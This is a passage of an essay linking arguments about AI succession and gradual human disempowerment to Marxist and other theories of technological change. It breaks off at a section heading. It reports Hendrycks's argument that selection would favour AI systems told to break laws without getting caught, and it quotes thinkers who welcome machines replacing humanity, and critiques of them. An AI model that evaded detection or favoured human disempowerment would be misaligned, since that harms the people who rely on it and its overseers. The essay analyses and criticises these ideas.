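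Suppose some companies tell their AI systems never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. Selection would favour the second kind, because it can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will sometimes do better. If the two start out equally common and the second spreads 10 per cent faster with each new version, it will outnumber the first by almost ten to one after 24 versions and more than a hundred to one after 50. Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish" because they help a system spread at others' expense, regardless of what, if anything, the system wants.

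The argument could fail by the same arithmetic. The 10 per cent advantage depends on particular courts, customers and regulators. If fines turned it into a 10 per cent disadvantage, the law-breaking systems would dwindle just as quickly. Dogs and sheep also meet Lewontin's conditions, and people have bred them to be docile. Hendrycks doubts that anyone will manage to do the same with AI, because companies and armies are competing too hard and the machines may change too fast. He grants that unprecedented global coordination could thwart the evolutionary process he describes. For now, "fitness" largely means usefulness to whoever pays for the system, and his biological argument rests on a premise about firms and states.

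Sutton thinks the age of replicators is ending, because living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI systems will design other AI systems. But as Hendrycks notes, selection needs only resemblance between generations. Designs that attract more chips and customers will become more common, whoever creates them.

### Predicting succession and welcoming it

Moravec and Sutton both expect a successor to humanity and welcome it. Moravec calls the machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form", and thinks we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Sutton ranks their arrival with the formation of stars, planets and life. Clark (2023) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 340* that Sutton, like Moravec, expects humanity to get a comfortable retirement. The philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capital itself is becoming intelligent,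 also welcomes the prospect but doesn't promise humans such a retirement.

In the abstract of a talk called *The future of AI*, Sutton wrote that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". But the inevitability of AI doesn't imply that we should embrace it. Few people think death is welcome just because it is inevitable.

Anyone who welcomes succession therefore needs a separate argument, and Sutton offered several in conversation with Patel. He said that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building one would be a triumph. He also argued that humanity's poor record is a reason to be open to change, and that people who insist that the whole future go their way will end up fighting each other over it. Patel replied that a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar still had reason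 to ask what the Bolsheviks intended. He added that regarding the machines as family was not enough, since the Nazis were human too. Sutton accepted that succession could turn out well or badly, and said that whether to feel pride or horror is "our choice", which largely undermines the inference that succession is good because it is inevitable.

If the strong form of premise 1 is false, the case for welcoming succession is weaker still, because the machines' civilisation could grow for millions of years with nobody to enjoy it.

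Hendrycks deplores the outcome he predicts. He accuses those who look forward to succession, including, by his account, the Google co-founder Larry Page and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, of confusing evolution with progress. Evolution also produces parasites and arms races, and it could trap the machines themselves in endless conflict. He argues that even someone who wanted a universe full of artificial minds would have no reason to hurry, because a botched transition could lose everything, while going slowly might lose a few galaxies a year at worst.

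Some people want humans themselves to become the successor. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the fashionable word "successionism" covers only those who would hand the world to AI. It leaves out the many in Silicon Valley who reject that idea but want machine-based versions of themselves to supersede the biological species. The difference matters greatly to someone who expects to be uploaded, but it may matter little to someone who can't afford uploading or doesn't want it.

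Others are resigned to a successor. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent machine to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it was too late to prevent its arrival. By late 2026 this outlook was called "handoverism", and prominent researchers were disowning it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Jan Leike of Anthropic denies that it is the laboratories' silent consensus, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control with the help of AI that monitors other AI. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a workable alternative except not building superintelligence. He also quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that organisations, whatever their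 original goal, converge on hastening the machine future and "giving more of oneself to it".

### How institutions could stop needing people

Roon's remark describes a handover that nobody decides on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this might happen without a sudden advance in AI or a machine that seeks power. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative.

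Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because someone needs their work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and production shifts towards what its new recipients want. In the milder version, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of economic activity, while in the harsher one machines outbid them for land and energy.

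Culture depends on people as well. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. Machines that write, select and pass on culture would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

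States need taxes, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to share power with the ruled, and Kulveit and colleagues explain much of mass schooling and the right to vote in the same way. Even a dictator needs police, who come from the population and may refuse to shoot at it. A government that taxed AI companies and commanded automated police would be free of both constraints. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore them more easily.

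These losses make each other worse. The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax the machines and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Moravec's plan for humanity's retirement has this weakness. He modelled it on the Gulf oil states, where oil revenue and foreign labour play the part of the robots and citizens enjoy free health care and undemanding jobs. Kulveit and colleagues use oil states as a warning, because governments funded by oil need little from their citizens and can give them little say. Both descriptions fit, since citizens can receive a generous pension without having the power to defend it.

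This argument explains parliaments, schools and wages by how those in charge depend materially on the people who do the work, which is how historical materialists explain institutions. Yet it comes from AI safety researchers, who cite Tilly and not Marx, and who leave out most of what a Marxist would say about class. They treat "humans" largely as one party and describe present institutions as "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they don't claim that these institutions are just. A Marxist would say that the institutions serve owners first, and that workers won what they get from them by threatening to withhold their labour.

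On that account, workers would lose power first, and owners might not keep theirs for long. Kulveit and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost out to entrepreneurs. It is a separate question whether capitalism could survive without workers.

### Would resistance still have leverage?

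People would presumably notice some of this and object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios hardly allow for such objections, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, movements and conflicts that have accompanied earlier technologies. He cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a single global slide.

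The charge is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues devote far more space to the pressures for adopting AI than to the people who might fight it. But they do consider resistance, and they expect unions to lose leverage once employers have an alternative to human workers, and protests to fail against automated surveillance and police. Jedlička mentions the point about police without rebutting it, and he doesn't explain how a strike would work against an owner who no longer needs the strikers. His precedents are mixed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters went on strike when studios still needed them.

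Suppose a strike costs an owner £1 million a day, and meeting the workers' demands would cost £50 million. After 50 days, holding out has cost more than giving in. If machines can make up 90 per cent of the lost output, it takes 500 days to reach that point, but the strikers' savings run out just as quickly.

However, leverage need not decline smoothly. If production can't continue without the work that machines can't do, a handful of technicians can shut down an almost fully automated plant. Their power might even grow as automation advances, and vanish only when the last task is automated. Wages could follow a similar path. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Workers would then be doing well when they most needed to organise.

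Jedlička's most original idea, the "social singularity", helps his case here. He defines it as a break in social life that comes from expecting a technological singularity. People who believe that machines are about to replace them may strike, vote or revolt years in advance, while employers still need their labour and governments still need their taxes. The prediction of a singularity could then help to prevent it. Jedlička doesn't promise that such revolts would succeed, and he notes that a failed one can entrench the existing order.

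Early resistance is therefore a serious objection to the claim that succession is inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that people lose power once nobody needs them. Its gains also might not last. A country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, as in Sutton's first step, so its restrictions might not survive without agreement abroad. And any bargain that workers struck while they were still needed would have to hold afterwards, when the other side could break it with few consequences.

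## Historical materialism on how technology changes society

Workers' ability to win lasting terms before machines replace them depends partly on whether new machines determine who holds power or powerful people decide which machines to build. Marxists have given both answers to this older question, and most start from the same page of Marx.

### The 1859 preface

In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx stated the conclusion that had guided his research since the 1840s.

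Historical materialism holds that when people produce what they live on, they enter into relations of production that they did not choose, and that these relations fit the stage their productive forces have reached. Together the relations form the economic structure of society. Law and politics, which Marx calls the superstructure, rest on this structure, and ways of thinking correspond to it.

As the productive forces grow, the relations of production that once helped them develop "turn into their fetters". A guild rule that allows each master three apprentices does little harm while weavers work at home on hand looms, but it rules out a mill with two hundred workers. This conflict between forces and relations begins an era of social revolution, in which the economic foundation changes and the superstructure follows "sooner or later". People fight out the conflict in law, politics, religion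 and philosophy, but Marx warns against explaining it by what they think they are fighting about.

He then adds that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that no higher relations replace it before their material conditions have matured inside the old society. So if capitalism has room for machines that do all research, nothing will replace it until it has built them. But nobody knows in advance how much room an order has, so a Marxist can say that capitalism still had room if it survives a crisis and that it had none if it falls.

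Marx calls capitalism the last form of production that sets classes against each other, and says that human "prehistory" closes with it. He therefore also predicted a discontinuous transition, but in the kind of society rather than the rate of growth.

### Cohen puts the productive forces first

The most careful defence of the preface is the philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986) reprints Cohen's summary of it alongside an almost opposite account by the historian Robert Brenner.

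Cohen makes two main claims. The development thesis is that productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history. The primacy thesis is that their level explains the relations of production, far more than the relations explain it. Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, break the argument into five steps before criticising it:

1. A given level of productive forces is compatible with only some relations of production.
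2. Productive forces tend to develop.
3. So they eventually outgrow the relations under which they developed.
4. The relations then change.
5. The new relations are the best available ones for further development.

Step 1 does not show whether the productive forces determine the relations of production or the reverse, because if advanced technology rules out slavery, then slavery also rules out advanced technology. Step 2 settles the direction, because if the forces keep growing and rarely shrink, the relations have to change when the two are incompatible. Cohen therefore treats the development thesis as the fundamental one.

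He derives it from three premises about people, none of which involves owners or classes. People live in scarcity, so they must work for most of what they want. They are rational enough to use a better method when they know of one, and intelligent enough to find better methods.

Cohen measures the productive forces by how little labour it takes to keep the producers alive and working. Suppose a farmer can work 60 hours a week and needs 50 of them to produce his own necessities. The other ten can meet a small part of a lord's needs. If better tools cut the 50 hours to 15, the surplus rises to 45 hours, enough for a much richer society. Cohen matches classless societies to no surplus, slavery and serfdom to a small one, capitalism to a moderately high one, and a new classless society to a massive one. He thinks workers would never freely impose on themselves the toil needed to get from a moderately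 high surplus to a massive one, so capitalism has to impose it.

This led him to forecast in the 1978 book that premature attempts at revolution, whatever their immediate outcome, would end in a restoration of capitalism. Russia restored capitalism thirteen years later. One case proves little, and the Soviet collapse has other explanations, but the forecast was clear and could have turned out wrong.

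Cohen is less clear about how capitalism becomes a fetter. He does not rely on Marx's theory of value, from which many Marxists derive a falling rate of profit. He argues instead that capitalism uses technology badly. When output per hour doubles, people could make the same goods in half the time, but firms that depend on sales prefer to make twice as many goods. On this account, the productive forces may keep growing indefinitely under capitalism, but capitalism fetters their sensible use. That weakens step 4, because people are less likely to overthrow a system that gives them less leisure than it could than one that has stopped working.

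### When intelligence is itself a product

In his third premise, Cohen takes human intelligence as given, but in an intelligence explosion, people, and later machines, produce intelligence. It becomes one of the productive forces, and each improvement adds to the ability to find the next.

This appears to favor the development thesis. If human intelligence is fixed, the premises support a tendency for the productive forces to grow, but not any particular rate of growth. If laboratories can manufacture intelligence, the tendency strengthens itself, and growth accelerates when λ exceeds β in the research equation. Cohen already regarded knowledge as the part of the productive forces most capable of development, so he would have had little difficulty adding machines that produce it.

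But the same change undermines his argument. The development thesis can break the tie in step 1 only if the forces have a reason to grow that does not depend on the relations of production. Human intelligence provides such a reason because every society has it, but manufactured intelligence has owners, who decide how much of it to make and what to use it for. Once growth depends mainly on their decisions, the relations help to explain the forces from the start.

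Scarcity and rationality also become harder to treat as universal. Levine and Wright ask "Scarcity for whom?" and use feudalism as an example. Warring feudal lords were always short of soldiers and revenue, which created pressure to increase farm output. Levine and Wright suggest that most peasants would have preferred life without lords, even with no technical progress, to slow progress under lords, but lacked the power to insist on it. Similarly, an AI laboratory is short of chips because of its plans, and a person whose job it automates may not have wanted it to pursue those plans.

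Full automation would cause two further problems for Cohen. First, once no human labour is needed to meet people's needs, his measure falls to zero and stays there however much the machines improve, so a later intelligence explosion would not count as growth. Second, his best example of step 1 depends on people operating computers. He argued that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computers, because people educated enough to operate them would revolt successfully. If computers operate themselves, this is no longer a reason to expect advanced technology to bring freer workers.

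### Explaining things by their effects

Marx also wrote, with Engels in *The Communist Manifesto*, that the bourgeoisie cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production. If capitalism therefore drives the development of the productive forces, how can those forces explain capitalism?

Cohen's answer is functional explanation, which explains something by the effect it tends to have. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Flight comes later, so it cannot have caused the bones, but the earlier fact that hollow bones would make flight easier explains why birds have them. Similarly, Cohen says capitalism prevails at a certain level of technology because it would develop technology further at that level. Capitalism's power over the productive forces is then part of the explanation rather than an objection to it.

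Variation and natural selection explain how the usefulness of hollow bones led to birds having them. Jon Elster, another of the analytical Marxists, wanted historical explanations to identify a similar mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022), he held that an explanation has to show the beliefs, desires and choices that produce the result. Cohen admitted that neither he nor anyone else had a good account of how the productive forces select the relations of production that suit them. He replied that people knew why birds had hollow bones before anyone could explain the genetics.

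That reply works for birds because so many animals fit their surroundings so well, but the evidence from history is much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the record patchy at best, with long periods in which societies stagnated or went backwards without a revolution. It also identifies a dilemma for Marxists. They could borrow Darwin's mechanism and say that people try out economic arrangements and the most productive ones survive, but because selection depends on accidents, they would then have to give up predicting where history is going.

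Competition between societies is the most promising candidate for the missing mechanism. *What is living and what is dead in the marxist theory of history* discusses Alan Carling's attempt to get past the deadlock between Cohen and Brenner. Carling argued, roughly, that class conflict produces different property systems more or less by chance, and that the more productive ones then spread at the others' expense. Vinge and Hendrycks argue similarly that rivals who refuse to automate will lose. The mechanism is real, but it selects for whatever helps a society win, which includes military strength as well as productivity.

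Without such a mechanism, the theory comes close to implying that history has a purpose. The philosopher Simone Weil accused Marx of attributing to matter the endless striving towards perfection that Hegel had attributed to mind. The same criticism applies to Sutton's remark that AI is the universe's next big step.

### Brenner puts property first

Brenner starts from the fact that output per person did not grow steadily for most of history since settled farming began. People invented things, but nothing made them keep inventing. He attributes this to who had access to land.

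Peasants who held their own land could feed themselves without buying much. Because harvests were uncertain, it made sense for them to grow a bit of everything and sell only what was left over. A lord could not dismiss peasants who had their own land, and they had no reason to work well for him, so new farming equipment brought him little return. He could raise his income more effectively by taking it by force from the peasants or other lords, so he invested in soldiers. The economy stagnated even though both peasants and lords were acting reasonably.

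Capitalism changes what it is reasonable for people to do. Someone who has no direct access to land or food must buy them, so he must sell something, and he must sell it as cheaply as his competitors do. He has to cut costs continually or go out of business. Brenner thinks that people specialise when they have no alternative, and he is arguing against Adam Smith, who thought that they specialise because trade benefits them.

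England is his main example. In his account, English peasants freed themselves from serfdom but failed to secure most of the land. Lords who could no longer command labour let their estates to tenants, who had to compete for the leases. Capitalism was an unintended by-product of a conflict in which lords and peasants were both trying to hold on to the old arrangements. In France, where peasants kept more of the land, this competitive pressure did not develop.

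This directly challenges the primacy thesis. If capitalism gets its productivity from constant pressure to cut costs, it could have begun without any new technique, by spreading methods that already existed. Brenner remarks that, on this view, a plague or an earthquake would be as plausible a trigger for capitalism as an invention.

He tests the claim by imagining that every estate worked by serfs somehow adopted cotton-spinning machinery. Output would rise a great deal, and he grants that denying this was development would be perverse, but the rise would happen only once. In the terms used earlier, a new technique can cause a jump in level, while a lasting change in the growth rate requires new property relations. He also doubts that a serf economy would have developed the machinery in the first place, although he leaves that question open.

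A machine that does research is a harder case than a spinning machine because it produces new techniques. A lord who owned one would not have to wait for the next invention, but he would still need a reason to run it, pay for its electricity and use the results. Brenner would expect him to use it to develop weapons. This predicts the direction of research more than its speed. Lords did improve their methods of war, and a ruler with automated researchers might improve them very fast.

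Brenner explains the origin of capitalism better than its spread. If capitalism arose by accident in one country, we still need to explain why it later spread to most of the world, and its greater productive power is the obvious explanation. A follower of Cohen can accept Brenner's whole account of England and say that capitalism lasted because it developed the productive forces.

### Wanting a change and being able to make it

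Levine and Wright accept that technology opens up possibilities and limits the alternatives to an existing society. They reject step 4 because a class may have every reason to change society and still lack the capacity, by which they mean the organisation, ideas and material resources it can bring to a struggle.

Cohen thinks that a class with an interest in changing how production is organised will gain the capacity to do it, because a class that could run production better will attract allies, while one that has become an obstacle will lose confidence. Levine and Wright reply that interest and capacity can move in opposite directions, sometimes because of technology. Better transport and communications let firms make parts in several countries and play their workforces off against each other. New equipment for police and armies makes uprisings harder. When managers monopolise technical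 knowledge, workers lose the ability to run the factory themselves. Levine and Wright made this argument in 1980, when it applied to technologies such as shipping containers and telephones, but it applies rather better to AI.

What each worker could lose also matters. Suppose a revolution would be worth £10,000 to each of a million workers, and one more participant raises its chance of success by one in a million. To a worker who considers only his own gain, joining is worth a penny, and he may lose his job. Levine and Wright think people join anyway to express anger, solidarity or conviction. But no theory of technology can predict when enough people will feel that way.

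Levine and Wright add that a society can be stuck without being in crisis. Marx believed that classical China's state prevented further development while no class existed that could replace it. If he was right, which they do not insist on, fetters produced centuries of stagnation rather than a revolution. A heavily automated society whose owners controlled the police might be stuck in the same way, except that its technology could go on improving.

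### Are forces and relations separate things?

Cohen and Brenner disagree about whether the productive forces or the relations of production come first. The sociologist Derek Sayer (1987), in *The Violence of Abstraction*, doubts that the two are distinct. He points out that Marx's preface defines neither of them, and defines the economic structure only as the sum of the relations. Cohen supplied sharp definitions because one thing can explain another only if they are distinct. Sayer thinks that Marx used the words more loosely on purpose, because what counts as a productive force depends on the society.

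His best example comes from *Capital*. In early workshops, owners divided a craft into small tasks and gave each worker one. This division of labour made the workshops productive, so it was a productive force even though it was a way of organising people rather than a separate object like a loom. Later it became a fetter because it held back the introduction of machines.

The philosopher Sean Sayers (1984) similarly argues in *Marxism and the Dialectical Method* that a machine taken out of all social relations is a piece of metal. It produces something only if people build, run and maintain it. Cohen could accept this, since a thing may need a setting to work and still be distinct from it. For example, a heart pumps blood only inside a body, but anatomists can describe it separately.

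Sayer's example is harder to answer, and modern research has the same feature. λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, reflects both technology and ownership, since an economist who measures it inside competing firms also measures the effects of their secrecy. The drawback of Sayer's approach is that a theory whose terms change meaning from case to case is difficult to refute, whereas Cohen's version has at least made claims that can turn out wrong.

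### Water, steam and machine tools

Two well-known histories illustrate the claim that ownership shapes technology. In *Fossil Capital* (2016), Andreas Malm argues that when British cotton mills switched from water to steam, mainly from the late 1820s to the 1840s, water still cost less per unit of power and many streams had capacity to spare. He therefore rejects the usual explanations that steam was cheaper or that the rivers were full.

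Steam power let mill owners build where workers already lived. A water mill had to stand by a fast stream, often far from any town, so its owner had to bring in workers, house them, and worry about replacing them if they went on strike. Streams also ran low in dry weather, and owners used to make up the lost time with very long working days, which the Factory Acts increasingly prevented. Reservoirs could have evened out the flow, but rival owners would have had to share the cost and control, and they often failed to agree. Malm draws on statements by manufacturers and factory inspectors, and on cost estimates from the time.

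Suppose that a mill saves £200 a year by using water power instead of steam, but would save £500 on labour by moving to town, where it would need a steam engine. The owner moves and buys the engine. If the villagers owned the mill, they would have no strikers to replace and might well keep the water wheel. The engine would be just as powerful, but they would not gain by installing it.

Critics can object that towns offered merchants, mechanics and cheap coal as well as obedient workers. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Nikolaus Wolf studied the industry's location in 1838 and found that water power, coal prices and access to markets all mattered, and that mills tended to stay where others already were. This makes labour one reason among several, but it still does not mean that the better engine won simply because of its technical superiority.

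David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is about the automation of machine tools, which cut metal parts. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate them. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the drawing into instructions on punched tape. The US Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control and later bought the machines for its contractors. Record-playback was largely abandoned.

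Drawing on company records, the trade press and interviews with engineers, Noble attributes the choice to managers and military planners who wanted to move control from the shop floor to the office. His critics answer that the Air Force needed aircraft parts with curves too complicated for any machinist to cut by hand, so there were no movements to record. They are probably right about those parts, but the question remains open for the simpler parts that most workshops made, because nobody spent comparable money on developing machines that recorded a machinist's movements.

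Noble himself found that managers gained less control than they had hoped, because the machines often went wrong without a skilled person beside them. In the early 1980s, Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German factories that used computer-controlled tools and found that the German firms were more willing to let operators program them. Similar machines therefore allowed different ways of dividing the work, which counts against any strong claim that technology dictates how people work, including the claim that numerical control was bound to deskill workers.

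Neither history refutes Cohen. He can say that steam and numerical control did raise productive power, and that capitalism prevailed because it kept finding such techniques. But both cases show that productive power can grow in more than one way, and the choice between techniques can decide who has power for decades.

### Does quantity turn into quality?

Friedrich Engels offered Marxists a more general reason to expect sudden breaks. He held it to be a law of nature, society and thought that gradual changes in quantity eventually produce a change in quality, as when water grows steadily hotter and then boils. He also borrowed an observation from Napoleon, which Sayers quotes, about French cavalry and the Mamelukes of Egypt, who were better riders but less disciplined. Two Mamelukes could beat three Frenchmen, a hundred of each were equal, and a thousand Frenchmen would beat 1,500 Mamelukes.

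In the smallest fight, a Mameluke was worth more than one and a half Frenchmen, but in the largest the reverse was true, because discipline counts for more as numbers grow. The advantage may have shifted smoothly, with no jump at a hundred men, and the winner changed when it crossed the point of equality. Sandberg's "linear" takeover by machines would be a break of the same kind, with dramatic results but no sudden change on the graph.

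The law fails as a prediction. Before the first battle, nobody could have used it to work out that the balance would tip at a hundred men rather than ten thousand, or that it would tip towards the French. It also gives no way to tell which quantities have a threshold. Engels's law fits ice, which melts at a definite temperature, but does not cover glass, which softens gradually over a wide range. Elster kept the idea only as a pattern that occurs fairly often, and left the question of where it occurs to research.

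A theory can predict a break if it includes a mechanism that determines the threshold in advance. The research equation includes such a mechanism, so someone who measured λ and β could predict whether growth would accelerate, assuming both stayed constant. Engels's law would describe the result equally well whether or not growth accelerated. Historical data are needed to establish whether past societies had thresholds of this kind.

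### What each reading says about a singularity

If the development of the productive forces explains changes in social relations, we should expect technology to cause a break in history. Machines that make wage labour unnecessary would turn wage relations into a fetter on further development, and new relations of production would follow. Cohen does not say how quickly this would happen. His theory describes change over long periods, in which a rising class has generations to organise. An intelligence explosion that lasted two years might end before any class could organise.

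On Cohen's reading, power goes to the class best able and most disposed to develop the productive forces at the time. If machines came to do this better than any group of people, the same rule would give power to the machines or whoever controlled them, a consequence few Marxists would welcome. This is the last step of Sutton's argument, with productive power in place of intelligence. A Marxist can object that machines are not a class, since they own nothing and have no interests of their own. That is true today, but nothing in the primacy thesis guarantees that it will stay true.

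If relations of production explain how technology develops, the pace and direction of a singularity depend on who owns the machines and what the owners stand to gain. Competing laboratories would automate research as fast as they could, because a firm that paused would lose its investors. But on Brenner's account the pressure to innovate comes from rivals, so a company or government that had left all its rivals behind would have less reason to continue. It might slow down, or use its machines to protect its position, as feudal lords used their surplus. Good and Chalmers do not expect such a slowdown, because in their argument each machine's ability to build a better one keeps the process going.

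Technology does not develop by itself in either reading. Cohen's explanation depends on people who want to escape toil, and Brenner's depends on people who will be ruined if they fall behind. Machines able to design better machines would still need someone to give them a reason to do so, unless they had acquired aims of their own. The closest thing to a test of Brenner's explanation would be a laboratory with a secure lead, no serious competitor and enough money. If its research kept accelerating, his explanation would be in doubt.

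## Other materialist accounts of technological change

Four prominent accounts hold that material and economic conditions explain technology better than genius does, without relying on Marx's theory of history or on class struggle. One explains new technologies as combinations of old ones, another by the slow reorganisation of firms, a third by energy and materials, and a fourth by the plans of the people who pay for research. They disagree about whether technology could cause a break in history.

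### Inventions built from earlier inventions

The economist W. Brian Arthur argues in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* that every new technology combines existing ones. His main example is the triode. In the early 1900s the American inventor Lee de Forest added a third electrode to a vacuum tube, hoping that it would amplify faint radio signals, but it didn't. In 1911 and 1912 he and several other engineers got an amplifier to work by combining the tube with ordinary circuit parts. A slightly different combination produced pure radio waves, which made broadcasting possible. In another circuit the tube acted as a switch, and engineers wired such switches together into early computers.

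Arthur argues that even penicillin, which Alexander Fleming found in a mould, became a treatment only when people used existing methods to isolate, purify and deliver it.

Arthur compares technology to a coral reef, which builds itself through the activity of small organisms, and he explicitly takes the human activity as given. He therefore doesn't answer Brenner's question of why people have more reason to innovate in some societies than in others. Feudal lords, for example, had little reason to combine existing technologies into new ones, even though many were available.

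Steady recombination can still produce sudden bursts of invention. Arthur (2016), in *Combinatorial Evolution*, describes a simulation in which a computer combined simple logic circuits and reused the ones that worked. A full adder, a circuit that adds binary digits, appeared after 32,000 steps. Adders for longer numbers followed quickly because they could be built from it.

*An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, asks whether anyone had ever doubted that technologies come from other technologies, and what the theory predicts. The criticism is fair, though mathematical versions of the theory do make predictions.

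### When recombination explodes

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, start from the observation that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of inventions. If every pair is equally likely to yield something new, then

dN/dt = μN²,

where N is the number of inventions and μ is the rate at which pairs succeed. This is the growth equation from the first section with φ = 2, so N reaches infinity at a finite date. *The TAP equation* (2022) studies a related model that counts combinations of more than two things, and its solutions grow even more violently.

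But inventions also become obsolete, and few engineers today combine anything with a steam whistle. Suppose each new invention combines k earlier ones, and a number γ between 0 and 1 measures how fast old inventions drop out of use. If they drop out gradually, so that even very old ones occasionally come in handy, there is an explosion only when

k(1 − γ) > 1.

With pairs, that means γ must be below ½. If usefulness instead decays exponentially, there is no explosion for any k, because in effect only the most recent inventions count. If only the latest 1,000 count, they form about 500,000 pairs both now and in a century, so inventions keep arriving at a constant rate. Early on, though, the curve looks just like one heading for infinity.

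Solé and colleagues also fitted the explosive version to American patents since 1980, and the best fit put the singularity in 2027. That prediction has failed, because the total of numbered US patents grew by only about half between the end of 2010 and June 2024, from nearly 7.9 million to 12 million, whereas the fitted curve implied roughly a fivefold increase. They had warned that choosing which years to fit was hard. In their data, patents grew exponentially during the industrial revolution, more slowly than that for most of the following century, and explosively only at the end.

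An AI that tests combinations faster raises μ. A single rise in μ can bring forward an explosion that was coming anyway, but can't cause one. To cause one, μ has to keep rising as technology improves, as it would with recursive self-improvement. An AI that had read every old patent might also find uses for forgotten inventions and so slow their ageing.

### Booms, crashes and golden ages

The economist Carlota Perez groups inventions into technological revolutions. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of interrelated innovations that can upset the whole economy, usually with a cheap new source of energy or material and a new infrastructure. She counts five: the early factories from the 1770s, steam and railways from the 1830s, steel and heavy engineering from the 1870s, oil and mass production from the 1910s, and information technology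 from the 1970s.

In Perez's account, each technological revolution begins with an installation phase, in which investors put heavy funding into the new technology, build more infrastructure than its revenue can yet support and create a bubble. The bubble bursts, but the infrastructure remains. If governments then regulate finance and spread the gains, a deployment phase follows, which Perez calls a golden age. Mass production, for example, began with Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913, went through the slump of the 1930s and reached full deployment only in the boom after 1945, when welfare states and suburbs created demand for its goods.

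Perez doesn't count AI as a sixth revolution, because it depends on the microprocessors and the internet of the fifth. She compares it to plastics, which entered almost every industry in the middle of the oil age without starting an age of their own. But she thinks AI could prepare a sixth revolution, perhaps in biotechnology and new materials.

Spending on AI is certainly following the pattern Perez would expect. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) put spending on data centres by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion over two years. At about the same time, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 95 per cent of the companies they surveyed were getting no return from generative AI. Perez told the columnist that she had never seen a golden age arrive without a crash. A crash might leave less of lasting use this time,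 because AI chips go out of date in a few years, whereas railway tracks last for decades.

The dates are a problem for Carlota Perez's theory. According to her website, a surge lasts 50 to 60 years, so the one that began in the early 1970s should be nearly over. But in 2024 Perez placed it on the threshold of its golden age and conceded that it had gone on much longer than the others. The theory has only five surges as evidence, and it is hard to refute if their length can vary this much.

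In Perez's theory, every revolution is a break that disrupts industries and forces new institutions on governments. The growth rate doesn't rise lastingly, however, because every surge matures and gives way to another. Machines that did research might bring the next revolution within years instead of decades, and her theory has no mechanism that would cause or prevent this.

### Forty years to rearrange a factory

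Economists in the late 1980s were puzzled that measured productivity was growing slowly while computers and lasers were spreading. David (1990) suggested in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that they look at electricity. Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but according to David's figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, in 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories.

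History News Network explains that a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove everything through belts, so owners stacked the floors around it and ran the whole line at one speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. Someone had to think of this arrangement first, and it required new buildings and different training.

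David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War, and they attribute this "discontinuity" to the delayed gains from factory electrification. Slow adoption therefore delays a sudden change but does not necessarily make it gradual. David and Wright treat the episode as one of several long swings in productivity, so it was closer to a jump in the level of productivity than to a lasting change in its growth rate.

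### Is AI spreading like electricity?

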